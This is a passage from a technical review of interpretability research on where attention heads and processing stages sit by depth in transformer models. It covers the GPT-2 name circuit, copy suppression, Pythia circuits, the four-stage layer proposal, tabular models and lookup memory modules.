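3. At "to", the last token, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal to the last position.
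4. The name movers, also at "to", compute their queries from the signal, which turns their attention away from "John". They attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. The negative name movers attend to "Mary" too, but lower its logit.

The induction heads would normally promote "went" as the next token after the second "John", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

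The S-inhibition signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. The resulting logit gap is roughly 2.31·p + 0.99·t. Here p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name, while t is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both parts inverted, the measured gap was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

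The table lists all 26 heads, with relative depths calculated from their layers.

| Class | Heads | Relative depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | 0–0.27 | 0.09 |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | 0.18–0.36 | 0.27 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.48 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68 |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.85 |
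| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.91 |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.95 |

Most of this order follows from the method, because path patching finds the heads that feed into a given head, and those can only be in earlier layers. The exact layers are less constrained. The longest chain has five attention steps, from previous-token heads through induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads to negative name movers. It could fit in layers 0 to 4, with the name movers in layer 3 and the negative name movers in layer 4, but both are at least six layers higher.

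The table is probably incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit gap. But they also found that the effect of removing some sets of circuit heads differed by up to 3.09 logits between the circuit and the full model. Heads outside the table must therefore be able to do some of the same work, and their layers are unknown.

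### Copy suppression in L10H7

It seems odd for a model to contain heads that argue against its own correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge the prediction, because a confident mistake is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, L10H7, on ordinary web text and found a more general function. Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

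1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that has already appeared. The residual stream at "and" now contains a component in the direction that raises the logit for "love".
2. L10H7 computes its query from this residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

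L10H7 must come after the heads it corrects because its query depends on a prediction made in earlier layers. In the name task, that prediction comes mainly from L9H6 and L9H9, the two name movers in the layer below. The third name mover, L10H0, runs in parallel with L10H7, so L10H7 can't read its output. L11H10, the other negative name mover, can read all three.

McDougall and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with one from a sentence with unrelated names. L10H7 and L11H10 then attended almost equally to the two names, with differences of 0.08 and 0.0006.

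They also checked the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To test the attention step, they used each token's output vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. In 95.7% of cases, the best-matching key was the one for the same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current input token instead, so L10H7 is not just matching repeated words.

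To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely to come next. They compared the resulting KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, D_copy, with the divergence D_mean from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The share explained is

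1 − D_copy / D_mean = 76.9%.

The figure falls to 45% when the comparison uses the absolute change in the model's loss on each token. The account of the query is also too simple. When the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the residual stream pointed towards each earlier token's output vector, 25% of the effect remained, or 61% after some corrections. The head's attention must therefore depend on other information too. In the name task, that information also comes from the name movers, so the evidence that L10H7 relies on them doesn't depend on the simplified account.

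The same mechanism seems to account for the heads that match a repeated pattern but suppress its continuation. Olsson and colleagues saw such heads only in their models with more than 16 layers, but GPT-2 small, which has 12, also has one. On repeated random text, L10H7 suppresses the continuation more strongly than any other head in that model.

### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The team classified eight of these as backup name movers, choosing heads that had a direct effect above 2% after the knock-out and did not belong to another class.

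Of the eight backup name movers, four attend to names and copy them much as the regular name movers do, two copy both names about equally, and L11H2 attends more to the first occurrence of the repeated name. The last, L9H7, attends to the second occurrence and lowers that name's logit. L9H0 and L9H7 cannot be reacting to the knock-out, because no name mover is in an earlier layer. They were presumably contributing all along and became noticeable once the stronger heads were removed. The other six, in layers 10 and 11, could respond to a missing name mover in an earlier layer.

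McDougall and colleagues compared how name movers affect the attention of backup and negative heads. When a name mover copies "Mary", backup heads attend less to "Mary", while negative heads attend more. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, and the negative heads stop suppressing it. Both changes raise the logit for "Mary". The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation in the layers above the name movers, and the rest comes largely from backup heads. The backup heads' response barely depends on the direction of "Mary" in the residual stream, so they probably don't detect a predicted name.

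The three name movers are not the only heads in the last layers that could perform this function. In a different copy of GPT-2 small, L10H10 might have the largest direct effect. The name movers would still lie between layers 9 and 11, but their average depth could shift by half a layer or more.

### The same circuit in GPT-2 medium

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads directly affected the output, as in the small model, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) then traced the full circuit in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. GPT-2 medium is the best available comparison for these heads because it comes from the same family as GPT-2 small and has 24 layers, twice as many.

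| Class | Heads named in GPT-2 medium | Relative depth | Average | Average in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L6H4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Induction | L6H15, L7H2, L9H3, L9H9 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Inhibition | L12H3, L13H4, L13H13 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Mover | L14H14, L15H14, L16H15, L17H4, L18H5, L19H15 | 0.61–0.83 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Negative mover | L19H1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

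The head classes appear in the same order in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small, but their positions fit neither constant relative depth nor constant absolute depth. Constant relative depth would put the average mover head at about layer 20 and constant absolute depth would put it at layer 9, but the actual average is 16.5. From the induction heads onwards, each class is 0.13 or 0.14 lower in relative depth than in GPT-2 small, so the relative spacing between these classes is almost the same. The circuit reaches the last layer in GPT-2 small, but GPT-2 medium has four more layers above the last head in the table.

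This neat shift may be partly a coincidence. The table includes only the heads that Merullo and colleagues name, and they say there are other movers. The negative mover average is the position of a single head. Relative depth also depends on the task. When the same researchers asked GPT-2 medium for the capitals of countries, they found movers in layers 16 to 21, with an average relative depth of 0.83. That is close to the average for the name movers in GPT-2 small, so a study comparing capitals in GPT-2 medium with names in GPT-2 small would have found nearly constant relative depth.

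In GPT-2 small, the suppression heads follow the movers' attention to the correct name and lower its logit. The larger model's negative mover, L19H1, instead attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the correct one. It is the most important head in the path-patching results. Its attention depends mainly on L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9, none of which is among the named movers. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be able to control movers and negative movers separately.

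Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the circuit works outside the name task. In their Colored Objects task, a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium used 25 of its 32 most important heads for both tasks, including most of the same movers, but answered only 49.6% of the colour prompts correctly. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and L19H1 mostly attended to the prompt's first token, as idle heads do. When the researchers forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The movers then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

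Their explanation for the original failure is that the inhibition heads may run before the signal they need is complete. The heads that gather information about which object the question concerns are in layers 11 to 13, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. This is speculative, but it illustrates that a head placed too early can't use information computed in later layers.

### Pythia models and newer evidence

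In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the name circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 12 to 32 layers. They divided the circuit into three links: from induction or duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, from S-inhibition heads to movers, and from movers and copy-suppression heads to the output. For each link, they measured the effect of the heads with the expected function as a share of the effect of all heads that could influence that point. The share stayed above 70% for the link to the output and was generally above 50% for the other two. These shares changed little after the circuit formed, even as individual heads joined and left it.

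The circuit doesn't recur exactly in every model. Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though the larger models do. Copy suppression also helps in Pythia, because both names are already likely by the time the suppression heads run, and these heads suppress the name that has occurred more often. Larger models spread each role over more heads, so the average layer for a role would be a less accurate guide to where any single head sits.

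These results support a common order of steps but give little evidence about depth. Tigges and colleagues give no head positions for the larger Pythia models, so we can't tell whether movers and suppressors keep their relative depth between 12 and 32 layers. The most informative case in Pythia 160M is head L4H6, which gained the ability to copy names after about 4 billion training tokens and lost it at around 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. It sits at a relative depth of 0.36, much earlier than any mover in the GPT-2 tables.

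The score that identifies L4H6 as a mover measures only whether the head would reproduce a name it attended to, not whether it used an inhibition signal to choose between two names. Still, a head evidently doesn't need to be near the output to copy a name.

Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". In the same model, Pythia 160M, the main successor head, L5H9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 became stronger. The function therefore moved from a relative depth of 0.45 to 1.00. A researcher who compared an early checkpoint of one model with a final checkpoint of another could mistake such a shift during training for an effect of model depth.

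*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) examined when the parts of the circuit develop by following 15 training runs in two model families. It found that accuracy on the name task drops below chance before it recovers. During the drop in Pythia 160M, a simple classifier identified the second "John" as a repeat from the residual stream at that position with 99% accuracy, though it already reached about 89% on an untrained model. The model's accuracy on the name task was only 41% at that stage. Replacing the repeated name with a new one raised the logit gap by 0.94 during the drop but lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery.

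The repeated name at first makes the model more likely to predict "John", and later more likely to predict "Mary". This suggests that plain copying develops first and inhibition second, the reverse of their order in the layers. By the end, the S-inhibition heads contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit gap as the name movers.

The layer numbers above come from two GPT-2 models and a few heads in one Pythia model, and none of these models has more than 24 layers. They can't show where movers and suppressors sit in newer families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, or in models with 48 layers or more.

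### Two readings of "late"

These heads might be near the output because they need a nearly finished prediction to work on, or training might put them there for some other reason.

The first explanation has direct support in GPT-2 small, where the suppression heads stop attending to the correct name when the name movers' input is removed. This explains why they come after the movers, but not how close they are to the output. If the movers were in layer 3, a suppression head in layer 4 would have a prediction to correct. The explanation therefore implies that suppression heads should shift with the movers as models get deeper. The gap between the average positions of movers and negative movers is consistent with this, at 0.11 of the depth in both GPT-2 models. However, heads other than the movers appear to control the one negative mover in GPT-2 medium, so the need for a prediction may not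 explain its position.

Suppression in a broader sense also occurs before the last layers. In GPT-2 medium, the inhibition head L12H3 sits just past the middle of the stack and writes against the tokens it attends to. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found that L8H10, one layer below the first name mover, makes the model's predictions less certain, as L10H7 and L11H10 do.

For the movers, the first explanation is weaker. A mover depends on a signal marking which name to avoid, and this signal could be ready by layer 2 or 3. L4H6 shows that training can produce a name-copying head well below the top, even if the head doesn't last. Movers may sit late because they write directly to the output. Few other heads use their results, so there is little pressure to place them early, and each additional layer lets the inhibition signal develop further. The Colored Objects failure fits this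 idea, but none of these experiments tested it by moving a head.

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why suppression heads form, and each implies a different range of depths. If the heads reduce overconfidence, they belong near the end, where the prediction is almost settled. This theory is supported by the finding that removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. If the heads counter early, indiscriminate copying, they could appear anywhere above the first copying heads. The third theory concerns models such as GPT-2 that use the same matrix for input and output tokens. Sharing the matrix makes each token tend to predict itself, and a head could correct that from the first layer onwards. This theory can't fully explain suppression heads, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still shows copy suppression, though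 more weakly.

Comparing the layer where the logit lens first shows the copied name with the layer of the main suppression head, across models of different depth, could separate these explanations. If suppression heads need a prediction to act on, the two layers should move together. If training puts these heads near the end of the stack regardless of where the prediction forms, the main suppression head should stay close to the last layer even when the name appears much earlier.

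## The four-stage proposal and its deletion and swap experiments

The name circuit consists of 26 heads that work on one type of sentence. Lad and colleagues instead studied whole layers on ordinary text. They removed layers or changed their order and measured how much worse the predictions became. Based on these results and other measurements, they proposed that language models work in four stages.

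| Stage | What the layers are said to do | Approximate position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and phrases | First layers | Attention to nearby tokens, subjoiner heads |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning and context | Up to about halfway | Word-sense probes |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway | Prediction neurons |
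| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer needed and settle the probabilities | Last few layers | Suppression neurons |

The stages overlap. Lad and colleagues count subjoiner heads, for example, as evidence for both of the first two stages.

The claim in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* became more cautious over time. The first version's abstract, from June 2024, hypothesised four "universal" stages across eight models, all from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The revised preprint added three more families and dropped "universal" from its abstract, which now describes stages observed across "diverse model families and sizes". The abstract published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 offers "a hypothesis" where the revised preprint had offered "a framework", and it renames the last stage "residual calibration".

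### Deleting and swapping single layers

The 16 models have between 12 and 48 layers. Phi comes from Microsoft, Llama from Meta and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Family | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small, medium, large, XL | 12, 24, 36, 48 |
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 24, 24, 32, 32 |
| Phi | 1, 1.5, 2 | 24, 24, 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 16, 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 24, 28, 36 |

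In each model, Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and, in separate runs, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. After each change, they ran the model, without retraining it, on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The altered models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy, which depends only on the token a model ranks first, but the damage varied widely by layer. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, and altering the last layer often damaged them severely, while changes to the middle layers had little effect. The GPT-2 models, however, tolerated a swap of their last two layers. Accuracy followed a similar pattern on ARC-Easy (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

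These results are hard to compare between shallow and deep models. One layer is 8% of GPT-2 small's depth but only 2% of GPT-2 XL's, so the same deletion is a milder intervention in the deeper model. Lad and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that models with more layers were more robust. That could be true even if shallow and deep models divided their work in the same way.

An earlier experiment had shown part of this pattern, a sensitive first layer and a robust middle, but no comparable sensitivity at the end. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) deleted single layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused an almost imperceptible rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

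### Detokenization

The embedding of a word piece, such as "ax" in "waxwing", carries little information about the whole word. Lad and colleagues propose that the first layers add this information by collecting it from neighbouring tokens.

The idea of detokenization goes back to *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic used the term for the function of neurons in early MLP layers that respond to words or phrases made of several tokens. They also described neurons in late layers that seem to do the reverse, turning words back into tokens. Lad and colleagues extended the idea from a type of neuron to a stage of the whole model, and speculated that the second half of a model is "in some sense" dual to the first.

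Part of the evidence for the four-stage proposal comes from the size of each sublayer's output. Attention's contribution relative to the MLPs is largest in the early layers and then declines. Attention to nearby tokens is also strongest in the early layers and falls with depth. Both findings would be expected if the early layers were putting words together from their pieces.

A subjoiner head provides more specific evidence. Ferrando and Voita (2024) introduced the term in *Information Flow Routes* for heads that join the pieces of a word. Lad and colleagues looked for such heads using two sets of 16-token sequences, one in which the last four tokens formed a single word and one in which they did not. In Pythia 2.8B, head L2H5, at a relative depth of 0.06, moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one. The last piece attended most strongly to the first piece and less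 to those in between, a pattern absent from the comparison set.

L2H5 moves information to a word's last token, where the concept-copying heads of Feucht and colleagues read the word's meaning. Those heads depend on some earlier component to gather it there. But L2H5 is only one head in one model. Lad and colleagues say that mechanisms for combining local context are denser in the first half of their models, a much wider region than the first few layers.

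The fall in local attention is weaker evidence because it has several possible explanations. Attention weights add up to one, so the share going to nearby tokens falls whenever the share going elsewhere rises. This would happen if more heads in later layers were idle and attended to the first token, or if more of them matched tokens far back in the text, as induction heads do. Previous-token heads also contribute to local attention in the early layers, and some of them support induction, which is unrelated to joining the pieces of a word.

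Csordás and colleagues provide some independent support for early mixing of local context. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's output is almost orthogonal to the residual stream it enters, so the layer adds new information without strengthening or erasing what is there. They interpret this as the layer integrating context from neighbouring tokens, but adding any other kind of new information would also produce a nearly orthogonal output.

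### Feature engineering

In the second stage, a model is supposed to represent what the text is about without yet predicting the next token. Lad and colleagues tested the first half of this claim with the Word-in-Context task, where the goal is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, would have different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to predict the answer at each depth.

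Across all the model families, probe accuracy rose until around the middle layers and then fell. The logit lens showed very little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the layers. Together, these results suggest that models represent meaning before they commit to a token.

The probes' accuracy, however, stayed between about 52% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. The peak shows where this information about word senses is easiest to read, but the probes recovered so little of it that other semantic features might peak elsewhere. Early layers may also make some progress toward the prediction that the logit lens cannot decode.

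The swap experiment provides separate evidence for a change near the middle. Lad and colleagues compared the outputs of individual sublayers before and after swapping adjacent layers l and l+1 in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, which have similar numbers of parameters but 48 and 24 layers respectively. A moved layer might keep producing its usual output or produce something like the output of the layer it replaced.

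In the region assigned to feature engineering, MLPs moved one layer earlier produced output closer to that of the layer they replaced than to their own usual output. This suggests that neighbouring layers perform overlapping computations, and that each layer's output depends on what earlier layers have left undone. About halfway through both models, this similarity dropped sharply and the outputs of neighbouring layers became closer to orthogonal. Lad and colleagues interpret this change as the boundary between the second and third stages.

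In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, the compared outputs of the attention sublayers became nearly orthogonal, while in GPT-2 XL they became more similar. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL has more redundancy because it has twice as many layers, but they also mention its use of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. A comparison of only two models cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the same proposed stage can involve opposite trends in attention.

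### Prediction ensembling

From about halfway, a model has to convert what it knows about the text into scores for particular tokens. Lad and colleagues studied this conversion through individual neurons in the MLPs. A neuron adds a fixed vector, w_out, to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. If W_U is the model's output matrix, the product

W_U · w_out

contains one number for each token in the vocabulary, which indicates how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's logit.

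In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) had used these numbers to classify neurons. For most of the relevant neurons, nearly all the numbers are close to zero and a few are extreme, so the distribution has high kurtosis. If the extreme values are mainly positive, the neuron promotes a small set of tokens and is a prediction neuron. If they are mainly negative, it is a suppression neuron.

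Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint of the models, become more common until about 85% of the way through, and then become rarer in the last few layers. At about the point where they appear, the KL divergence between the logit lens output and the final prediction starts to fall much faster. This is the clearest agreement between two measurements in the proposal, and it holds in models with very different numbers of layers.

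The density of these neurons varies greatly between model families. In some Phi models, almost 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues report densities in Phi five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Phi-1 has fewer of these neurons than its successors, and its KL divergence also falls more slowly. So two models can have the stage at a similar depth but rely on these neurons to very different extents.

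"Ensembling" is the idea that many neurons each contribute to the next-token prediction. It would explain why deleting one middle layer does so little harm, since the prediction would rarely depend on any single contribution. Lad and colleagues tested it with the suffix "-ing". They collected 24-token contexts, half of them followed by a token ending in "ing", and selected 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. Probes that read several neurons predicted the suffix better than any probe that read only one. With enough prediction neurons, a probe exceeded the model's average accuracy.

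This is consistent with voting but does not establish it. A classifier with several informative inputs will usually beat one with a single input, even if the model never combines those inputs in the same way. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and probes on these did about as well as the full model. Showing that the model adds up votes would require disabling larger and larger groups of neurons and checking that its predictions get worse gradually.

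### Residual sharpening

Toward the end of the model, prediction neurons become less common, but the logit lens output keeps getting closer to the final prediction, sometimes faster than before, so something else must be responsible. Lad and colleagues suggest suppression neurons, which are densest in the final layers and outnumber prediction neurons there. MLP outputs are also largest near the end, so these layers change the residual stream considerably. Lad and colleagues propose that they remove features that earlier layers used but that would now add noise to the prediction.

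Lad and colleagues measured the model's confidence with the entropy of the logit-lens prediction, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. In some models, including Pythia, entropy sometimes rises in the final layers, so the last stage does not always sharpen the prediction. The suppression neurons may be removing wrong alternatives when entropy falls and reducing excessive confidence when it rises. The published version calls this stage "calibration", which covers both effects, unlike "sharpening".

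They also copied blocks of three or five layers at different depths, measured the entropy of the final output, and took the results as evidence for this last stage. This kind of experiment can show which layers affect confidence, but not whether they do so by deleting obsolete features, because a layer that promotes the leading token would also lower the entropy.

GPT-2 fits this part of the proposal less well. It tolerates a swap at the end, and attention spikes in its final layers, whereas in the other families attention gives way to the MLPs. Lad and colleagues speculate that the cause is GPT-2's use of the same matrix for input and output. If so, the final stage depends partly on a design choice that many newer models do not make.

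### From sensitive layers to stages

The deletion and swap results motivated the four stages but could not have identified all four on their own. Deleting or swapping layers does a lot of damage at the start, little in the middle and often a lot at the end, which distinguishes at most three regions. The robust middle contains both feature engineering and prediction ensembling, and deleting a single layer does not reveal a boundary between them. The evidence for that boundary comes from the neurons, the logit lens and the comparison of sublayer outputs.

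Sensitivity to deleting the first layer is also poor evidence for detokenization in particular. Belrose and colleagues point out that Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image-recognition networks with residual connections depend unusually heavily on their first layer. These networks have no tokens to join. Any first layer has to convert raw input into a form the rest of the network can use, and deleting it gives every later layer an input unlike those it received in training.

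Deleting the last layer is similarly hard to interpret. No later layer can compensate for its loss, and training has fitted the output matrix to its output, so we would expect damage whether the layer sharpens predictions, makes new ones or does something else. Lad and colleagues suggest that the order of the first and last layers matters because these layers change the residual stream so much. If so, the damage from deleting a layer reflects the size of its contribution more than its function.

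A small effect is just as hard to interpret. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of the seven major models examined. Suppose layer 10 writes a vector and layer 11 removes most of it. Deleting layer 10 may then have little effect, because layer 11 would have removed most of its output anyway, and that small effect reveals almost nothing about what layer 10 computes. Swapping the two layers disturbs both the original contribution and its correction.

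### Where known attention heads fall

Lad and colleagues examined only one type of attention head in detail, the subjoiner head. But their 16 models include GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, so the heads of the name circuit can be compared with the proposed stages.

In those two models, the circuit's induction heads have average relative depths of 0.48 and 0.34, within the feature engineering range. The mover heads average 0.85 and 0.72, within the prediction ensembling range, which makes sense for heads that copy an answer to the output. The agreement is only loose because prediction ensembling covers almost half of the stack, so a head type could move by 0.3 or more as models get deeper and remain in the same stage.

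The suppression heads match the proposal less closely. In GPT-2 small they are in the last two layers, within the proposed suppression stage. But in GPT-2 medium, the negative mover L19H1 is at a relative depth of 0.83, close to where prediction neurons are most common. Either the last stage begins earlier in GPT-2 medium, or suppression by attention heads follows a different schedule from suppression by neurons.

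The stages may also scale differently with depth. Prediction neurons peak at roughly the same relative depth in shallow and deep models, which supports the stronger claim that stages keep their relative positions. But the last stage occupies "the final few layers", which may be a roughly constant number of layers rather than a constant fraction. Three layers would be a quarter of GPT-2 small but only 6% of GPT-2 XL.

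### Easy words and hard words

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averages over a million tokens might also hide differences between tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) followed different kinds of prediction through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the tuned lens instead of the logit lens. Their study is relevant to when prediction begins, though it does not directly test the four stages.

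After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token is one of the ten most common tokens in English more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early guesses change before the last layer. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model with little information about the context can do no better than guess a common word. They call the overall process "guess-then-refine".

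The lens could have caused this result, since training it on ordinary text might teach it to favour common tokens. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training a version in which the most frequent token influenced training 1,000 times less often, but that token still dominated the early guesses. The logit lens may therefore miss something in the early layers, but it mostly misses a default guess that carries little information about the particular text. This agrees with the proposal that the model mostly develops its predictions in later layers.

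However, the depth at which the right answer appears varies widely. The table gives the average layer at which the eventual prediction first reaches the top rank in the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B. Gupta and colleagues counted facts only when the model answered correctly.

| Predicted token | Approximate layer |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Third token of a three-token fact | 12 |
| One-token fact | 15 |
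| Noun, verb or adjective | Near 20 |
| Second token of a three-token fact | 20 |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 |

Prediction ensembling may start halfway through the stack on average, but the starting point varies by token. For the last token of "New York City", the answer is available before the midpoint, probably because "New York" already determines it. The first token of a long answer becomes available close to the depth where prediction neurons become less common.

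If a model predicts "the" by default, "the" will already rank first whenever it turns out to be right, so the early appearance of determiners does not show that the model finished a calculation sooner. This objection is weaker for the later tokens of facts, which are seldom among the ten most common tokens.

Gupta and colleagues also found a two-step process in multiple-choice tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, the models usually moved the four letters to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers. The later layers then selected one of them. To test this without a lens, they recorded the residual stream at the answer position while the model classified a sentence as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question.

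When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but beyond a transition layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers apparently could no longer restore the right set of options, which is evidence that processing really does change around the middle of the model. But three of the four models have 32 layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the transition stays at the same relative depth in models with more layers.

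### Models that read tables

Tabular foundation models are a more distant comparison. They are transformers that classify the rows of a table, such as patients with or without a disease, after seeing labelled rows as examples. They have no words to assemble or next token to predict. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) adapted the deletion and swap experiments to six of these models, using 49 small two-class datasets.

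In the tabular models, much as in language models, skipping an early layer did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late layer usually did little. But the tabular models were considerably more sensitive to swaps than language models, and their last layer mattered less. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that some layers have adapted to the output of a specific preceding layer. They also note that a swap disturbs two layers at once and may be harder to recover from than a deletion.

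To see when an answer becomes available, they trained a separate decoder for each layer. These decoders performed well even in early layers, long before the model's own decoder did. From the gap between the two, along with other measurements, they identified four stages that correspond loosely to those of Lad and colleagues:

- Latent mapping converts the encoded table into a form that later layers can use, and takes the place of detokenization.
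- Feature engineering and labelling separates the classes and forms provisional labels, so much of the answer is ready early.
- Prediction ensembling brings the representation into line with the model's own decoder. It is clear only in TabPFN v2 and TabPFN 2.5.
- Prediction calibration adjusts the confidence and the threshold between the classes.

The researchers conclude that the stages are spread differently over the layers in tabular models than in language models. This supports at most a common order of stages, and even that depends on how broadly one defines a stage. The third stage is barely visible in four of the six models, and the researchers renamed the other three stages to fit what tabular models do.

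The differences among the six models are more informative about the first stage. TabICL and LimiX-2M process the table more extensively before it reaches the main stack of layers, and both depend less on their early layers. LimiX-16M lacks LimiX-2M's extra preprocessing and depends more on its first layers. This fits the view that a first layer is crucial when it has to prepare raw input and less important when another component does. In a language model, that preparation would include detokenization and possibly other steps.

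Rezaei Balef and colleagues also trained a small model with a single layer that runs six times. It performed almost identically to a version with six different layers, while a model that ran one layer once did clearly worse. Distinct stages therefore do not seem to require distinct weights, at least on this task and at this scale. The same layer can perform a different computation on each pass because its input, the residual stream, has changed.

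### A lookup memory for phrases

If language models spend their first layers assembling familiar words and phrases, a component that supplies these directly should reduce the load. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built something close to this. Engram, which Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, is a memory module that separates the storage of fixed patterns from the computation in the layers. It works as follows:

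1. The module maps variants of a token, such as the same word with and without a capital letter, to a single identity.
2. It takes the most recent two or more tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn each such sequence into positions in large tables.
3. It retrieves the learned vectors stored at those positions and joins them into one memory vector.
4. It compares the memory vector with the current residual stream to compute a gate. If the memory doesn't fit the context, the gate suppresses it. Otherwise the module adds the retrieved information to the stream.

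*Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a later paper on compressing the tables, reports that the gates tend to open for multi-token names and fixed phrases, the patterns that detokenization is supposed to handle. Engram's usefulness for these patterns shows that a model can get this information from a table without assembling it through attention.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with Engram modules at layers 1 and 14, counting from 0, and 196 billion parameters divided equally between them. DeepSeek's researchers chose these layers to balance memory use across the hardware during training, so the modules' position is not good evidence about where a model needs information about local phrases. The arrangement also does not confine this work to an opening stage, because the module at layer 14 supplies local phrases well after the first few layers.

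Open gates alone aren't enough evidence that an Engram model's early layers do less detokenization. If those layers do less, deleting one should hurt the model less than it hurts an otherwise identical model without the module, much as it hurts TabICL and LimiX-2M less than the other tabular models. The Engram model's early heads should also attend less to neighbouring tokens. Deleting layer 0 might still hurt just as much, because that layer runs before the first lookup and supplies the context that the first gate uses.

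## The three-phase proposal: mixing, compression and refinement

Lad and colleagues based their four stages mainly on experiments that damaged layers and on the effects of individual neurons. In the paper on attention sinks and compression valleys, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the stack by the size of the first token's vector, and call their account Mix-Compress-Refine. In most language models, this vector becomes enormous after a few layers, stays that way through the middle of the stack and returns to a normal size near the end. The paper came out in October 2025 and was published at ICLR 2026.

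| Phase | Approximate depth | First token's vector | Typical attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Ordinary size | Spread over many tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | Extremely large | Mostly on the first token |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Closer in size to the others | Sharp, often on the current or preceding token |

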